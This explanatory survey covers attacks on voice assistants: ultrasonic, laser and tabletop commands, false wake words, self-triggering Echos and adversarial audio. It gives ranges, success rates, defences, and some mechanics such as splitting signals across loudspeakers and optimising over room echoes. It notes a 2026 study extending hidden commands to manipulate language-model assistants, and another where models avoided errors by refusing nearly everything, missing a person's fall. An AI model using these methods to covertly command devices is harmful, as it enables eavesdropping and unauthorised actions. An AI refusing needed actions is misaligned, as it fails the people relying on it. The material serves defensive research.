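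In one test, the ultrasound had to wake the device. In the other, a researcher woke it by hand and the ultrasound supplied only the command. The team counted an attempt as a success only if the device recognized every word correctly. The table gives the greatest distances at which attempts succeeded for ten of the devices.

| Device | Command | Wake word |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
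| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 tablet | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| Lenovo ThinkPad T440p | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 car | 10 cm | not applicable |
| iPhone 6s | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 cm |

The Apple devices all ran Siri, yet their results differed greatly, which suggests that the differences came from their microphones and circuits. Software also made some difference. On the same iPhone SE, Siri accepted commands from 30 cm away, but voice search in Google's Chrome browser accepted them from only 16 cm. These results are best cases because the researchers adjusted the signal for each model and aimed it at the microphone that responded most strongly.

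Noise made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise, 80% of the time with café noise and 30% with street noise. The shorter "Hey Siri" worked 90% of the time with street noise. Commands containing a phone number or a web address failed more often than common phrases, because one wrong digit makes them fail. A portable version built around a smartphone worked from up to 2 cm away, or 27 cm with a small amplifier. If a phone checked its owner's voice, the attacker also needed a voice that would pass the check.

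Song and Mittal, working independently at Princeton, achieved a longer range in the same year with a more powerful loudspeaker. In a closed meeting room, an Android phone carried out all 50 commands from 3 metres and an Amazon Echo carried out 40 of 50 from 2 metres. They attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone.

### Attacks from further away

Loudspeakers aren't perfectly linear either, so if an attacker turns up the power enough, an ultrasonic loudspeaker produces an audible copy of the command that people nearby can hear. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (the same main title as Song and Mittal's paper), Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018) avoided this by dividing the signal among many loudspeakers.

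If one loudspeaker plays only the carrier and another plays only v · cos(2πft), squaring the first signal gives a constant and squaring the second gives v², so neither produces v, the intelligible command. The signals combine only at the microphone, which squares their sum and recovers v. The v² from the second loudspeaker can still be audible, so Roy's group split the speech into narrow frequency bands and played them through different loudspeakers. This pushed most of the leakage below 50 hertz, where human hearing is poor. They calculated the split to keep the total leakage below the threshold of hearing, and measured it at 5 to 10 decibels below that threshold.

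An array of 61 small loudspeakers woke an Amazon Echo from 24 feet (7.3 metres) in about half of the attempts. The longest distances were 27 feet for Siri on an iPhone 5s and 30 feet for a Samsung S6. Whole commands had a slightly shorter range. The attack also worked from outside a house through open windows, but closed windows and doors stopped it. Roy and colleagues thought more power might overcome that.

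Later groups have attacked from further away or with smaller equipment. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) lists a later version of DolphinAttack that reached an iPhone X from 19.8 metres, using 40 loudspeakers and a bulky external power supply. The device built for the 2025 paper fits in a travel bag. It sends ultrasound through a 3D-printed structure called an acoustic metamaterial, whose internal passages block audible leakage and concentrate the ultrasound. Its average success rate across 12 phones and speakers was 76% at 8.85 metres.

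A success rate of 76% may understate the danger, because an attacker can repeat a command. The bag's software repeated commands and had the phone switch its wireless hotspot on and off to confirm that it was carrying them out. The complete sequence succeeded in 47 of 50 trials.

### Through the table

Ultrasound also travels through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) attached a disc costing about $5 to the underside of a table. The disc vibrates when it receives a voltage, and the vibration spreads through the tabletop in all directions and reaches any phone lying on it. The phone's orientation and other objects on the table made little difference, whereas ultrasound in air needs a fairly clear path.

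In tests 30 cm from the disc, the attack worked on 15 of 17 phones, 11 running Google Assistant and four running Siri. It failed on the Huawei Mate 9 and the Samsung Galaxy Note 10+. A Xiaomi phone with the same version of Android as the Mate 9 was vulnerable, so the Mate 9's protection probably came from its body or microphone. The attack worked through metal, glass and fibreboard, and along a metal table it reached 30 feet (9.1 metres), the length of the longest table the team could get.

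Yan's group also held a two-way conversation with the phone's assistant. Their first command lowered the volume so that people nearby were unlikely to notice the assistant's answers, but a microphone under the table could still pick them up. They used this method to make a phone read out a passcode from a text message, and to make a call in which a synthetic copy of the owner's voice asked a friend for an access code. The attacker doesn't have to stay in the room, but somebody has to hide the equipment there first.

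*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) improved the signal sent through a tabletop. Higher frequencies travel through it faster, with speed roughly proportional to the square root of the frequency, so the parts of a command arrive at slightly different times and the words smear. SUAD uses the sound of someone putting the phone down to estimate how far away it is. It then distorts the command in advance so that travelling through the table largely undoes the distortion.

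They tested six phones: the iPhone 12 and 13, Samsung's Galaxy S6 and S24, the Huawei Mate X6 and Google's Pixel 3. The median rate of waking the assistant was above 89.8%, compared with at most 74% for their reproduction of SurfingAttack. Commands succeeded at least half the time up to 158 cm away on wood, 145 cm on glass and 121 cm on steel. With the stronger of two signals, the success rate fell from 84% through a 10 mm wooden board to about 33% through a 20 mm one.

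The reproduction of SurfingAttack reached only 49 cm on steel, while Yan's group reported 9.1 metres for metal. Both attacks can cover an ordinary desk, but the groups used different tables, and their results differ too much to treat either distance as typical.

### Ordinary loudspeakers and light

Zhang and colleagues avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them. They also expected carriers below 20 kHz to fail, since a microphone's filter would let the carrier through along with the speech. In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu showed with NUIT that this range can work. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) report in *METAGUARDIAN* that NUIT operates around 18 kHz and succeeds more than 80% of the time at 3.8 metres.

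NUIT is important because ordinary loudspeakers can play such frequencies. An attacker could deliver the command through a phone, laptop or television without being nearby or owning special equipment. The loudspeaker and the microphone can both belong to the victim. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) extends the method from short commands to the longer instructions needed to manipulate assistants built on language models.

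Light Commands, by Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020), uses a laser instead of sound. The laser shines on the microphone, and its brightness rises and falls with the waveform of a spoken command. The microphone responds with an electrical signal much like the one speech would produce. Liu and colleagues give the range as 110 metres, far longer than that of any of the ultrasonic attacks. The attacker needs costly equipment and a clear line of sight to the microphone. The beam can pass through a closed window, which stopped Roy's ultrasound, but a curtain would block it, as would turning the speaker away from the window.

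### Keeping the signal out

The most direct remedy is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues point to the iPhone 6 Plus as one that resists well. In Yan's tests, the speech recovered inside the two resistant phones was roughly 26 and 40 decibels weaker than in the others. Mass-produced phones can therefore resist ultrasonic commands, though perhaps by accident, since Apple's later iPhone 7 Plus accepted them from 18 cm away. A filter in front of the amplifier would also help, but most microphones are sealed units that neither an owner nor a software update can change.

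Ning, Wang and Tang designed MetaGuardian, a 3D-printed resin cover for existing devices. Its three small cavities resonate at different frequencies and absorb sound between 16 and 40 kHz, while side channels let speech reach the microphone. They tested it on five phones and four smart speakers against their own reproductions of DolphinAttack, Roy's attack and NUIT. At half a metre, the cover blocked more than 93% of attempts. It blocked every attempt at the greatest distances that the original attacks had reached, but that result is less informative because an attack barely works at the edge of its range.

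In the test, devices with the cover recognised all the ordinary commands from 20 volunteers and a synthetic voice. The team also shone a laser pointer at the cover and measured no light coming through, but did not try to send a command by laser. The phone version measures 40 by 25 by 15 millimetres, and its designers admit that such covers are bulky and unattractive. The cover may also interfere with ultrasound features such as gesture control. To guard against attacks through a table, one of SurfingAttack's inventors suggested to SciTechDaily simply putting the phone on a tablecloth, since soft woven fabric transmits little of the vibration.

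### Detecting and jamming hidden commands

A device may be able to recognise an ultrasonic command by the distortion left when its microphone squares the signal. Zhang's group trained a simple classifier on ten recordings of "Hey Siri", half of them sent by ultrasound, and it correctly identified which of the other 14 were ultrasonic. Because the test used one phrase and 24 recordings, it shows only that ultrasonic and ordinary recordings differ.

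Roy and colleagues based a fuller test on the leftover term, v². Part of it falls below 50 hertz, where human speech has almost no energy, and it rises and falls with the voice. Because v² is never negative, it also makes the peaks of the waveform larger on one side than on the other. Their detector measures the energy below 50 hertz, how closely that energy follows the voice, and how lopsided the waveform is. An attacker can add noise to hide the match with the voice, but the noise raises the low-frequency energy, which reveals the attack.

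In 12 hours of recordings, seven of them of attacks, the detector caught 99% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. But attacks are far rarer in homes than in this test. If the numbers of attacks and genuine commands were proportional to their hours of recording, the detector flagged almost 3% of genuine commands as attacks. At that rate, a household that gives its assistant ten commands a day would get about two false alarms a week.

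The detector may not work on newer hardware either. Ning, Wang and Tang recorded one ultrasonic command 30 times on several devices and found that the three measurements varied between devices by 17%, 22% and 81%. The detector accepted the attack as genuine on the iPhone 14 Pro, Xiaomi 14 and Pixel 8 Pro. The researchers were promoting a rival defence, and a manufacturer could adjust the detector for each device model, but the result suggests that one setting won't suit every microphone.

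A device with several microphones can check for ultrasonic commands by comparing what each microphone picks up. Air absorbs ultrasound much faster than speech, so an ultrasonic command should lose noticeably more strength between two microphones about 7 cm apart. Roy's group found that this check worked well until they aimed two ultrasonic beams at the device from opposite sides, which evened out the difference. Ning, Wang and Tang describe EarArray as looking at differences in timing between microphones. They credit it and similar software with success rates above 90%, but object that these systems switch the assistant off when they detect an attack. Many smart speakers also don't give outside software access to the raw audio, so only the manufacturer could install such a check.

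SUAD defends against ultrasonic commands by jamming them, which doesn't require switching anything off. The phone continuously plays a faint signal at 18 kHz. If an ultrasonic command arrives, the microphone mixes the two, which shifts the jamming signal down to audible frequencies, where it overlaps the command and makes the recogniser misread it. Without an attack, the signal remains a faint high-pitched background that hardly affects speech recognition. Liu and colleagues computed the signal in much the same way as an attacker computes adversarial audio, but to protect the phone's owner.

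The defence blocked over 98% of SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack attempts at 50 cm, and ordinary spoken commands still worked. However, it would have to run whenever the assistant is listening, and some children might hear it. An earlier system, AIC, interferes with the attack using an extra loudspeaker array, which would be impractical on a phone.

### Whether current devices are still affected

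Recent tests show that some devices released since 2017 still have the weakness. The portable attack in the travel bag worked on the iPhone 14 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot, and SUAD worked on the Galaxy S24 and the Mate X6. Ning, Wang and Tang tested nine devices, including the iPhone 16 Pro, Pixel 8 Pro and HomePod mini, but mainly measured how well their cover protected them. Some attacks got past the cover at half a metre, so at least some of the nine devices respond to ultrasound.

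The newest phones in these tests went on sale in late 2024, and models from 2025 and 2026 may have better microphones. Older devices will stay in use for years, and Alexa+ does not change their microphones. Unless Amazon has added a check for ultrasonic commands, an Echo that accepted them under the old Alexa probably still does.

It is harder to say how often anyone uses these attacks. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote that, as of 2020, researchers had openly conducted out-of-band attacks only in laboratories. The 2025 travel-bag tests were more realistic, with a target in another building and a victim walking outdoors, but researchers staged those too.

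## Wake words and accidental activation

A command from a loudspeaker or an ultrasonic transmitter usually has to trigger the wake-word detector first. The detector can fail by missing the wake word, which annoys the owner, or by responding to another sound, which starts an unintended recording.

### How the detector decides

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, broke into the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo to see how it recognises its wake word. The model for the word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes, but running it used about half of the processor's time, so a much larger model would have needed a faster and more expensive chip. Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, report that companies update the wake-word models on devices far less often than the recognisers in their data centres, so a weakness in a wake-word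 model may last longer.

The Echo's detector gives the latest stretch of sound a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.57 wakes the device. The Echo registers a score between 0.1 and 0.57 as a near miss, but its light stays off and it uploads no audio. The threshold for waking drops to 0.43 when the Echo is playing music or handling a call, presumably because the wake word is harder to pick out from other sound.

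A lower threshold catches more mumbled or distant wake words, but also more sounds that merely resemble them. At 100 scores a second, the detector makes 360,000 decisions an hour, so an error rate of one in a million would wake the device about once every three hours. Neighbouring scores cover overlapping sound, so real errors come in clusters. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors, but the owner would have to repeat the wake word more often.

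### How often devices wake by mistake

Schönherr's group put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over each one's indicator. They played 13 English recordings, each 24 hours long, of television series, news and speech-recognition training data. They played each recording twice, then replayed each suspicious passage ten times. Two reviewers discarded any activation caused by the wake word itself or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

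A false-activation rate of r per hour, in a home where the device is exposed to speech for h hours a day, gives

activations per year = r × h × 365

For "Alexa", the team confirmed 99 false activations in 312 hours of audio, or 0.32 an hour. At that rate, a television on for four hours a day would cause roughly 460 a year (99 ÷ 312 × 4 × 365). The table applies the same calculation to all the English wake words.

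| Wake word | False activations in 312 hours | Per hour | Per year at four hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 197 | 0.63 | 920 |
| Alexa | 99 | 0.32 | 460 |
| Computer | 77 | 0.25 | 360 |
| Amazon | 57 | 0.18 | 270 |
| Echo | 43 | 0.14 | 200 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 16 | 0.05 | 75 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 0.03 | 37 |

Most of the sounds that caused accidental activations were phrases similar to the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". A car horn in *The Simpsons* also triggered "Alexa", but six hours of recorded noise without speech caused no activations. The researchers recommend two-word wake words, which take the user almost no effort. However, "Echo" did better than several longer words, so length is not the only factor. A wake word also needs to sound different from common phrases in the local language. German forecasters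 often say "am Sonntag" (on Sunday), which the detector easily confuses with "Amazon".

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix series twice to seven speakers in the United States. The Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana, had 54 distinct false activations, an Echo Dot listening for "Echo" had 53, and Apple's HomePod had 51. The Invoke's total combines both playings, so its average for one playing was between 27 and 54, or 0.2 to 0.4 an hour. The higher figure in the abstract, 0.95 an hour, is a maximum.

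The studies agree on the general scale but not on Apple, whose HomePod was among the worst devices in one and the best in the other. Different counting rules probably explain part of the disagreement. Dubois's team counted every activation unless the exact wake phrase appeared in the subtitles, and most of the activations it counted recurred in fewer than a quarter of playings. Schönherr's team dropped activations that failed to recur in ten replays, and found Apple's less repeatable than Amazon's or Google's. Both counts are more than six years old, and manufacturers may have improved their detectors. In 2020, Dubois's team had already noticed that Echo Dots no longer responded to some passages that had activated them three months earlier.

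### What the devices recorded and sent

When an Echo's detector classifies a sound as the wake word, the device starts streaming audio to Amazon's cloud, where a larger model checks for the wake word again. If that model doesn't detect it, the cloud signals the Echo to stop. This takes one or two seconds, by which time the Echo has uploaded at least that much sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the cloud model does detect the wake word, the upload can easily run to ten seconds or more.

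The cloud models accepted about half of the false activations in Schönherr's tests, but the share varied widely. Microsoft's model accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197 false activations. Cortana might activate by mistake hundreds of times a year in a household, while very little of the household's conversation would pass the cloud check.

If Alexa woke by mistake 460 times a year, the cloud accepted half of those activations, and each accepted one lasted ten seconds, Amazon would receive about 38 minutes of unintended sound a year. This estimate is probably too high, because Dubois's team found that only about a tenth of false activations lasted that long, even on some of the worst devices. Ten seconds is still enough to record a sensitive part of a conversation.

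Neither team found evidence of constant secret recording. For Amazon's and Google's speakers, the lights seen on camera matched the recordings listed in the user's account in at least 96% of cases. Dubois's team found four activations that lit up a device but were missing from the account, and network traffic suggested that three of them had sent audio. Schönherr's group found one clear exception to the rule that a device lights up when it transmits. Xiaomi's speaker appeared to upload sounds that almost triggered it, so that they could be checked again, while its light stayed off.

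### Finding false wake words, and blocking real ones

An attacker may prefer a false wake word to the real one because people nearby are less likely to recognise it. Schönherr's group searched for candidates by comparing how words sound. They counted how many of the wake word's speech sounds one would have to substitute (S) or delete (D), and how many extra sounds one would have to insert (I), to turn it into the candidate, and calculated

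distance = (s · S + d · D + i · I) / N

where N is the number of sounds in the wake word and s, d and i are weights. The weights that best predicted false activations were 1.46 for substitutions, 1.30 for deletions and 0.24 for insertions. Detectors apparently tolerate extra sounds much better than missing ones. A refined version also took account of which sounds were involved. Of the 100 words that it ranked closest to "Computer", 32 woke the device when read by a synthetic voice, compared with 17 when all changes counted equally. Applied to real dinner conversations, it picked out "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon" and "my cereal" for "Hey Siri".

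*LeakyPick* (2020) reports 89 English words that reliably woke an Echo Dot set to "Alexa", 52 of which were fairly different from "Alexa" on a measure of pronunciation. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) generated false wake words with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful candidates. The best ones worked every time on Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri, and 70% of the time on Samsung's Bixby. But they would do little to disguise an attack, because they sounded so much like the real wake words that a listener might also confuse them.

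Li and colleagues instead composed guitar music that stops an Echo from recognising "Alexa". They didn't have Amazon's model, so they trained a copy using the design Amazon's researchers had published. They then adjusted the pitch and loudness of the notes to cause as many errors as possible in the copy, and simulated echoes from different rooms so that the music would work through a loudspeaker.

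The music also worked on a real Echo. Its F1 score, a measure that falls with both missed and false detections, dropped from 92.5% to 11.0%. If all the errors were missed wake words, the share of wake words the Echo responded to fell from 86% to about 6%. Ordinary music at the same volume interfered much less. Adversarial audio rarely transfers this well between full speech recognisers, but here the attacker knew the design and only had to push a yes-or-no decision towards "no". Missed wake words are a nuisance in a kitchen, but they could distract a driver who keeps repeating a command.

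### Broadcasts, a misdirected message and a lawsuit

A detector can also recognize the wake phrase correctly and still respond to the wrong source. In April 2017, Burger King ran a television advertisement in which an actor said "OK Google" and asked about the Whopper burger. Google Home speakers in viewers' homes started reading out the Wikipedia article on the Whopper. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement. Triggering them required no hacking because the wake phrase was public and the speakers could not distinguish the actor's voice from their owners' voices.

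News programmes can wake smart speakers by accident. In the 96 hours of news that Schönherr's group played, presenters woke the speaker 62 times by saying "Amazon", 49 times when talking about the company and 13 when talking about fires in the rainforest. Similar-sounding words woke it only 12 times.

A false activation is more serious if the assistant mistakes the next words for a command. In 2018, a woman complained that Alexa had sent one of her contacts an unrequested voice message. Amazon said the device had misheard background speech as "Alexa" and "send message", according to *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* (Loynds, 2026). News reports in 2019 that employees were listening to customers' recordings caused an outcry, and many companies paused the practice.

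Customers also sued Apple in the United States, alleging that Siri had recorded private conversations after accidental activations. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement made public in January 2025. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether such accidental recording is unlawful.

### Alexa versus Alexa

A smart speaker has a loudspeaker a few centimetres from its microphones. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa versus Alexa*, showed that an Echo would obey commands in audio it was playing itself, so an attacker didn't need a second loudspeaker in the room. The attacker could connect a phone to the Echo by Bluetooth during a short visit, then return later and play commands from outside the house. Or they could persuade the owner to open a malicious skill (an Alexa app) that played an internet radio station. The radio route could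 reach many homes at once, but the researchers tested only Bluetooth.

An Echo normally lowers its volume when it detects the wake word, so longer commands failed when the Echo itself was playing them. The researchers found a flaw that kept the volume up. By exploiting it, they got a third-generation Echo Dot to turn off a light in 14 of 15 attempts, call the right phone number in 11 of 15 and make a purchase in all five. The recording could also include the "yes" needed when Alexa asked for confirmation.

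Another flaw let a skill stay open in silence for more than an hour, when it should have closed after eight seconds without a reply. The team used such a skill to impersonate Alexa in three volunteer households. It intercepted all 41 requests and passed back plausible answers. Everyone noticed the delay but thought it was a bug, and only one person restarted the device.

The commands were ordinary synthetic speech that everyone in the same room heard but nobody two rooms away did, so the attack suited times when the house was empty or the family was asleep. Commands hidden in music worked badly. Even with heavy distortion, at most 2% of the samples produced a complete command.

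Esposito and colleagues reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them as medium severity. Threatpost wrote in March 2022 that Amazon had patched the ability of an Echo to command itself, but it quoted a narrower statement from Amazon. The company said it had fixed "the remote self-wake issue with Alexa Skills" caused by long silences, and that it monitored skills for malicious behaviour. It did not mention Bluetooth. Loynds wrote in July 2026 that someone who paired with an Alexa device might still be able to control it with recorded sounds, though they would have to be on the property. The fix therefore seems to have blocked the attack that could spread across the internet, but perhaps not the one that uses Bluetooth.

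### What the defences cost

All the major manufacturers run a second check in the cloud, which allows the small detector on the device to be fairly permissive. But a sound has to leave the house before it can be checked there. Schönherr's group suggested that the device transcribe speech locally and send nothing until it has detected a request with high confidence. It would then send only the wake word for checking, and send the request once the cloud had confirmed the wake word. That would take more computing power than a cheap speaker has, and Amazon has since ended local processing on the few Echos that offered it.

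An Echo ignores advertisements by comparing incoming sound with acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of known recordings. The first-generation Echo stored 50, mostly for current Amazon commercials, and the cloud held a larger set. If a presenter says the wake word live, Amazon can detect many devices sending the same sound at once and signal them to stop. An attacker's clip played in only one home would match no fingerprint and would not reach Amazon from many devices at once. The fingerprints also pose a privacy risk, because the Echo reports its matches to Amazon, which could use them to work out what people watch.

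A device could avoid responding to its own audio by checking that audio for wake words before playing it, or by using several microphones to tell whether a sound comes from its own loudspeaker. But it might then ignore an owner who speaks while, for example, the wake word is playing in a song. Google instead lets owners adjust the detector's sensitivity, so they can choose between more false activations and more missed ones.

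Muting the microphone prevents accidental activation completely, but few people do it. Of 18 Echo owners Esposito's team surveyed, 12 never muted theirs and four rarely did. Push-to-talk is less drastic. According to WOWO's *Your Fire TV May Have a New AI Assistant*, people with a Fire TV Stick generally hold down a button on the remote while they speak, whereas the Fire TV Cube can listen hands-free. Requiring a button press stops the television from waking its own assistant, but the user needs the remote and a free hand.

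### Listening without a wake word

Follow Up Mode, which Amazon introduced in 2018, kept Alexa listening for five seconds after an answer (MacRumors, 2018). Alexa+ extends the idea to whole conversations. On some Echo Show devices, which have a screen and a camera, people can interrupt without the wake word if they are in view and facing the screen, according to Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+*.

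During this listening, the wake word no longer protects the household. One false activation could also lead to several exchanges instead of one. The assistant has to judge from the words, the voice or the camera whether somebody is talking to it. Amazon's researchers have described a classifier that separates requests from background speech. When Alexa+ doesn't understand a request, it asks a clarifying question, according to Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+*. That helps with garbled speech, but television dialogue may be clear and still not be meant for Alexa.

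In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that process video, and in some set-ups sound, could make this judgement. They acted out 17 scenes in a home, including conversations between people and commands from a television. In 14 of them, the right response was to do nothing. The researchers estimated that simple detectors for wake words, poses and on-screen text would have acted in all 17. Single models acted wrongly in at most four of the 14, and usually in none or one. However, they took none of the three actions they should have, including raising the alarm when someone fell.

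The test shows that replacing the threshold with a language model still leaves a trade-off between missed and false activations, and that a model can look safe simply by refusing nearly everything. The results can't show how well Alexa+ would do, because the test had only three scenes that called for action and used models much smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

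## Adversarial audio played in a room, and tampered speech models

Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings stopped working when played over a loudspeaker. To attack a device across a room, an attacker has to design a sound that still works after travelling through the air. Alternatively, the attacker can tamper with the speech recogniser before it goes into a product, and then the owner's ordinary speech may be enough to trigger the attack.

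### What a room does to a sound

Loudspeakers and microphones strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. In *Metamorph*, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020) measured this in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb sound. They placed four phones half a metre from a loudspeaker and played a tone that swept through the frequencies of speech. The phones' microphones responded in broadly similar ways, but between 2 and 4 kHz the response of an iPhone 8 varied by 6 decibels and that of a Samsung S7 by 3. Even without echoes, these distortions put wrong letters into every transcript of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples.

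An ordinary room adds echoes. If a loudspeaker plays a single click, the microphone records the click and then a trail of fainter copies that have bounced off walls and furniture. This trail is the room impulse response, h. A longer sound x behaves like a series of clicks of different strengths, one per sample, each with its own trail. The microphone records the sum of them all, plus the background noise n:

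y[t] = Σ_k h[k] · x[t − k] + n[t]

The sum is called a convolution. If echoes last 0.3 seconds and the device takes 16,000 samples a second, each sample it records combines 4,800 samples of the original sound.

The damage depends on how strong the echoes are compared with the direct sound. If a single echo has a fraction a of the direct sound's amplitude, the combined amplitude ranges from 1 + a times the direct sound's at some frequencies to 1 − a times at others, where the two partly cancel. The strongest and weakest frequencies differ by 3.5 decibels when a is 0.2 and by 19 decibels when a is 0.8. In the Metamorph measurements, the direct sound dominated at half a metre, and an office, a corridor and a flat all distorted the signal in much the same way. At 8 metres the echoes were relatively stronger, and the office and corridor distorted the signal differently.

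The pattern of peaks and dips also changes when the device moves. A 4 kHz sound has a wavelength of about 8.6 centimetres, so making the echo's path 4.3 centimetres longer turns a peak at that frequency into a dip. An attacker can't correct for this without knowing almost exactly where the microphone is. Distance hurts the attack mainly by making echoes and background noise louder relative to the direct sound. The drop in volume matters less, because recognisers even out the loudness before they process the sound.

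Ordinary speech survives all this because words differ from each other in many ways at once. A minimal adversarial change has no such margin.

### Optimising for many rooms at once

If the attacker knew h, they could include it in the calculation and compensate for it. But measuring it requires a recording from the victim's own device. The standard answer is to collect or simulate many rooms and look for one change δ that works well on average:

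minimise (1/N) · Σ_i ℓ(f(h_i ∗ (x + δ) + n_i), y) + c · ‖δ‖

Here ∗ is convolution, and h_i and n_i are the impulse response and noise of room i out of N. The other terms are the same as in the formula for a file-based attack. Convolution consists of multiplications and additions, so the gradient can pass through it. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. *Metamorph* used 370 impulse responses that other groups had recorded in 21 places, including a stairway and a church. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a study of speaker verification, proposes a neural network that simulates the replay instead.

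The sound tends to become more noticeable because δ now has to work in the least favourable rooms too. A faint detail that depends on the exact timing of two frequencies may help in one room and hurt in another, so it adds little on average. Features that survive in every room tend to be louder and closer to real speech. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) saw this in *CommanderSong*, where they hid commands in songs and designed them to withstand increasing amounts of noise. More songs worked, but their acoustic features moved away from the original music and towards the spoken command.

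### Hidden commands, 2016 to 2020

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) distorted the spoken command itself rather than hiding it under another sound. They converted it into acoustic features and rebuilt a sound from those features alone, with added noise. This removed much of what people use to understand speech but kept most of what a recogniser uses. They knew nothing about Google's model, so they adjusted the process by trial and error until a phone recognised the command and a person struggled to understand it.

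Their loudspeaker stood about 3 metres from a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 running Google Now, the company's assistant at the time. The commands measured 88 decibels at the phones, against 73 decibels of recorded crowd noise. The phones recognised 60% of the hidden commands and 85% of plain ones. Beyond 3.5 metres they recognised nothing. How well a command was hidden depended heavily on the words:

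| Hidden command | Phones recognised it | Listeners understood it |
|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 95% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 40% | 94% |

"Call 911" was not hidden at all, perhaps because Americans know the phrase so well. The listeners could replay the clips and earned a bonus for correct answers, so someone who heard a command once at home would probably do worse.

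The group also attacked an open-source recogniser whose code they could read. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) reports that no listener worked out even half the words in those commands. Nextgov tried to repeat the attack on Google's assistant by playing the researchers' YouTube clips from laptops, with limited success. The assistant once misrecognised "What is my current location" as "Frank Ocean". Abdullah and colleagues later criticised hidden commands of this period for often working only with particular microphones and loudspeakers.

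Yuan's group extended the attack to neural networks and hid the commands in music, which people would choose to play. They had full access to the Kaldi recogniser and put 12 commands into 26 songs. The songs always worked when fed in as files, and the added sound had 12% to 20% of the music's amplitude. For songs played aloud, the researchers modelled the effects of the loudspeaker, room and microphone as random noise. They recorded these songs on an iPhone 6S from 1.5 metres away and passed the recordings to Kaldi, which recognised 60% to 96% of the command, depending on the wording and the loudspeaker. These appear to be percentages of words, so the share of complete commands may have been lower.

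In the version played aloud, the added sound had more than 80% of the music's amplitude. Of 204 people surveyed, 65% on average heard something abnormal in these songs, compared with 15% to 28% for the file versions. But most of those who gave a cause blamed the loudspeaker or poor radio reception, and nobody identified a word of the command. The owner of a device might well turn off the music without suspecting an attack.

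In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) attacked commercial products without access to their models. They assumed that a company's devices use much the same recogniser as the transcription service it sells to developers. They used about 1,500 queries to that service to label many variants of the commands, then trained a small imitation of its recogniser on the labelled variants. They refined each song against both the imitation and a much better Kaldi model. Fang's group later used several recognisers in a similar way.

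The method produced a working song for 39 of 40 commands on Google Assistant, a Google Home Mini, Microsoft's Cortana and a first-generation Amazon Echo. A song counted as working if the device obeyed it at least twice in up to 30 plays. In a separate comparison, which gives a better idea of reliability, eight commands played ten times each from 5 to 15 centimetres away succeeded 46 times out of 80. The older CommanderSong recordings failed in all 80 attempts. One of the new songs reached the Echo from 2 metres.

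That comparison also included a control that many studies lack, a plain synthetic voice mixed into the same song. At the same loudness as the hidden commands, the voice worked nine times out of 80, always with the same command. When the researchers made it loud enough to work about as often as the hidden commands, 43% of listeners picked out more than half the words on first hearing. Nobody did so with the hidden commands, although 66% heard noise and 16% thought someone was talking. According to the *Devil's Whisper* demonstration page, the commands become easier to understand once a listener knows what they are. An owner who has just seen the lights go off might recognise the command if the song played again.

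*Metamorph* returned to a white-box attack, on DeepSpeech, and achieved a much longer range. After optimising over the 370 impulse responses, it trained a second network to identify which recording conditions a sound had been prepared for, then altered δ until that network could no longer do so, which removed features that suited only one place. In a previously unmeasured office, the sounds produced the exact target text every time up to 5 metres, 90% of the time at 6 metres and about half the time at 8. The success rate was above 85% at 11 of 20 positions behind partitions or round a corner. Success was much lower with a Nexus 5X, a cheap phone, than with an iPhone or a Samsung.

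A second version changed only the parts of the clip that mattered most for recognition, which improved the sound quality but reduced the range. It worked more than 90% of the time at 3 metres but only 5% of the time at 8 metres. Fifty volunteers compared both versions with the originals and noticed a difference about 90% of the time. They heard changed words in at most 2% of the clips in which they noticed a difference. When they judged each clip without the original for comparison, they accepted 42% of the second version's music clips as originals, compared with 89% of the real originals.

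The phones in the *Metamorph* tests only recorded the sound, which DeepSpeech transcribed afterwards, so no assistant carried out a command. Preparing a six-second clip took five to seven hours on the graphics card used in the study.

### Commercial assistants since 2020

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that doesn't query the target. Its sounds worked on Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, iFlytek's recogniser and an Amazon Echo 52% of the time on average, with an added sound about a third as strong as the carrier. Fang's group did better in 2024, succeeding every time on two devices with a change about half as strong.

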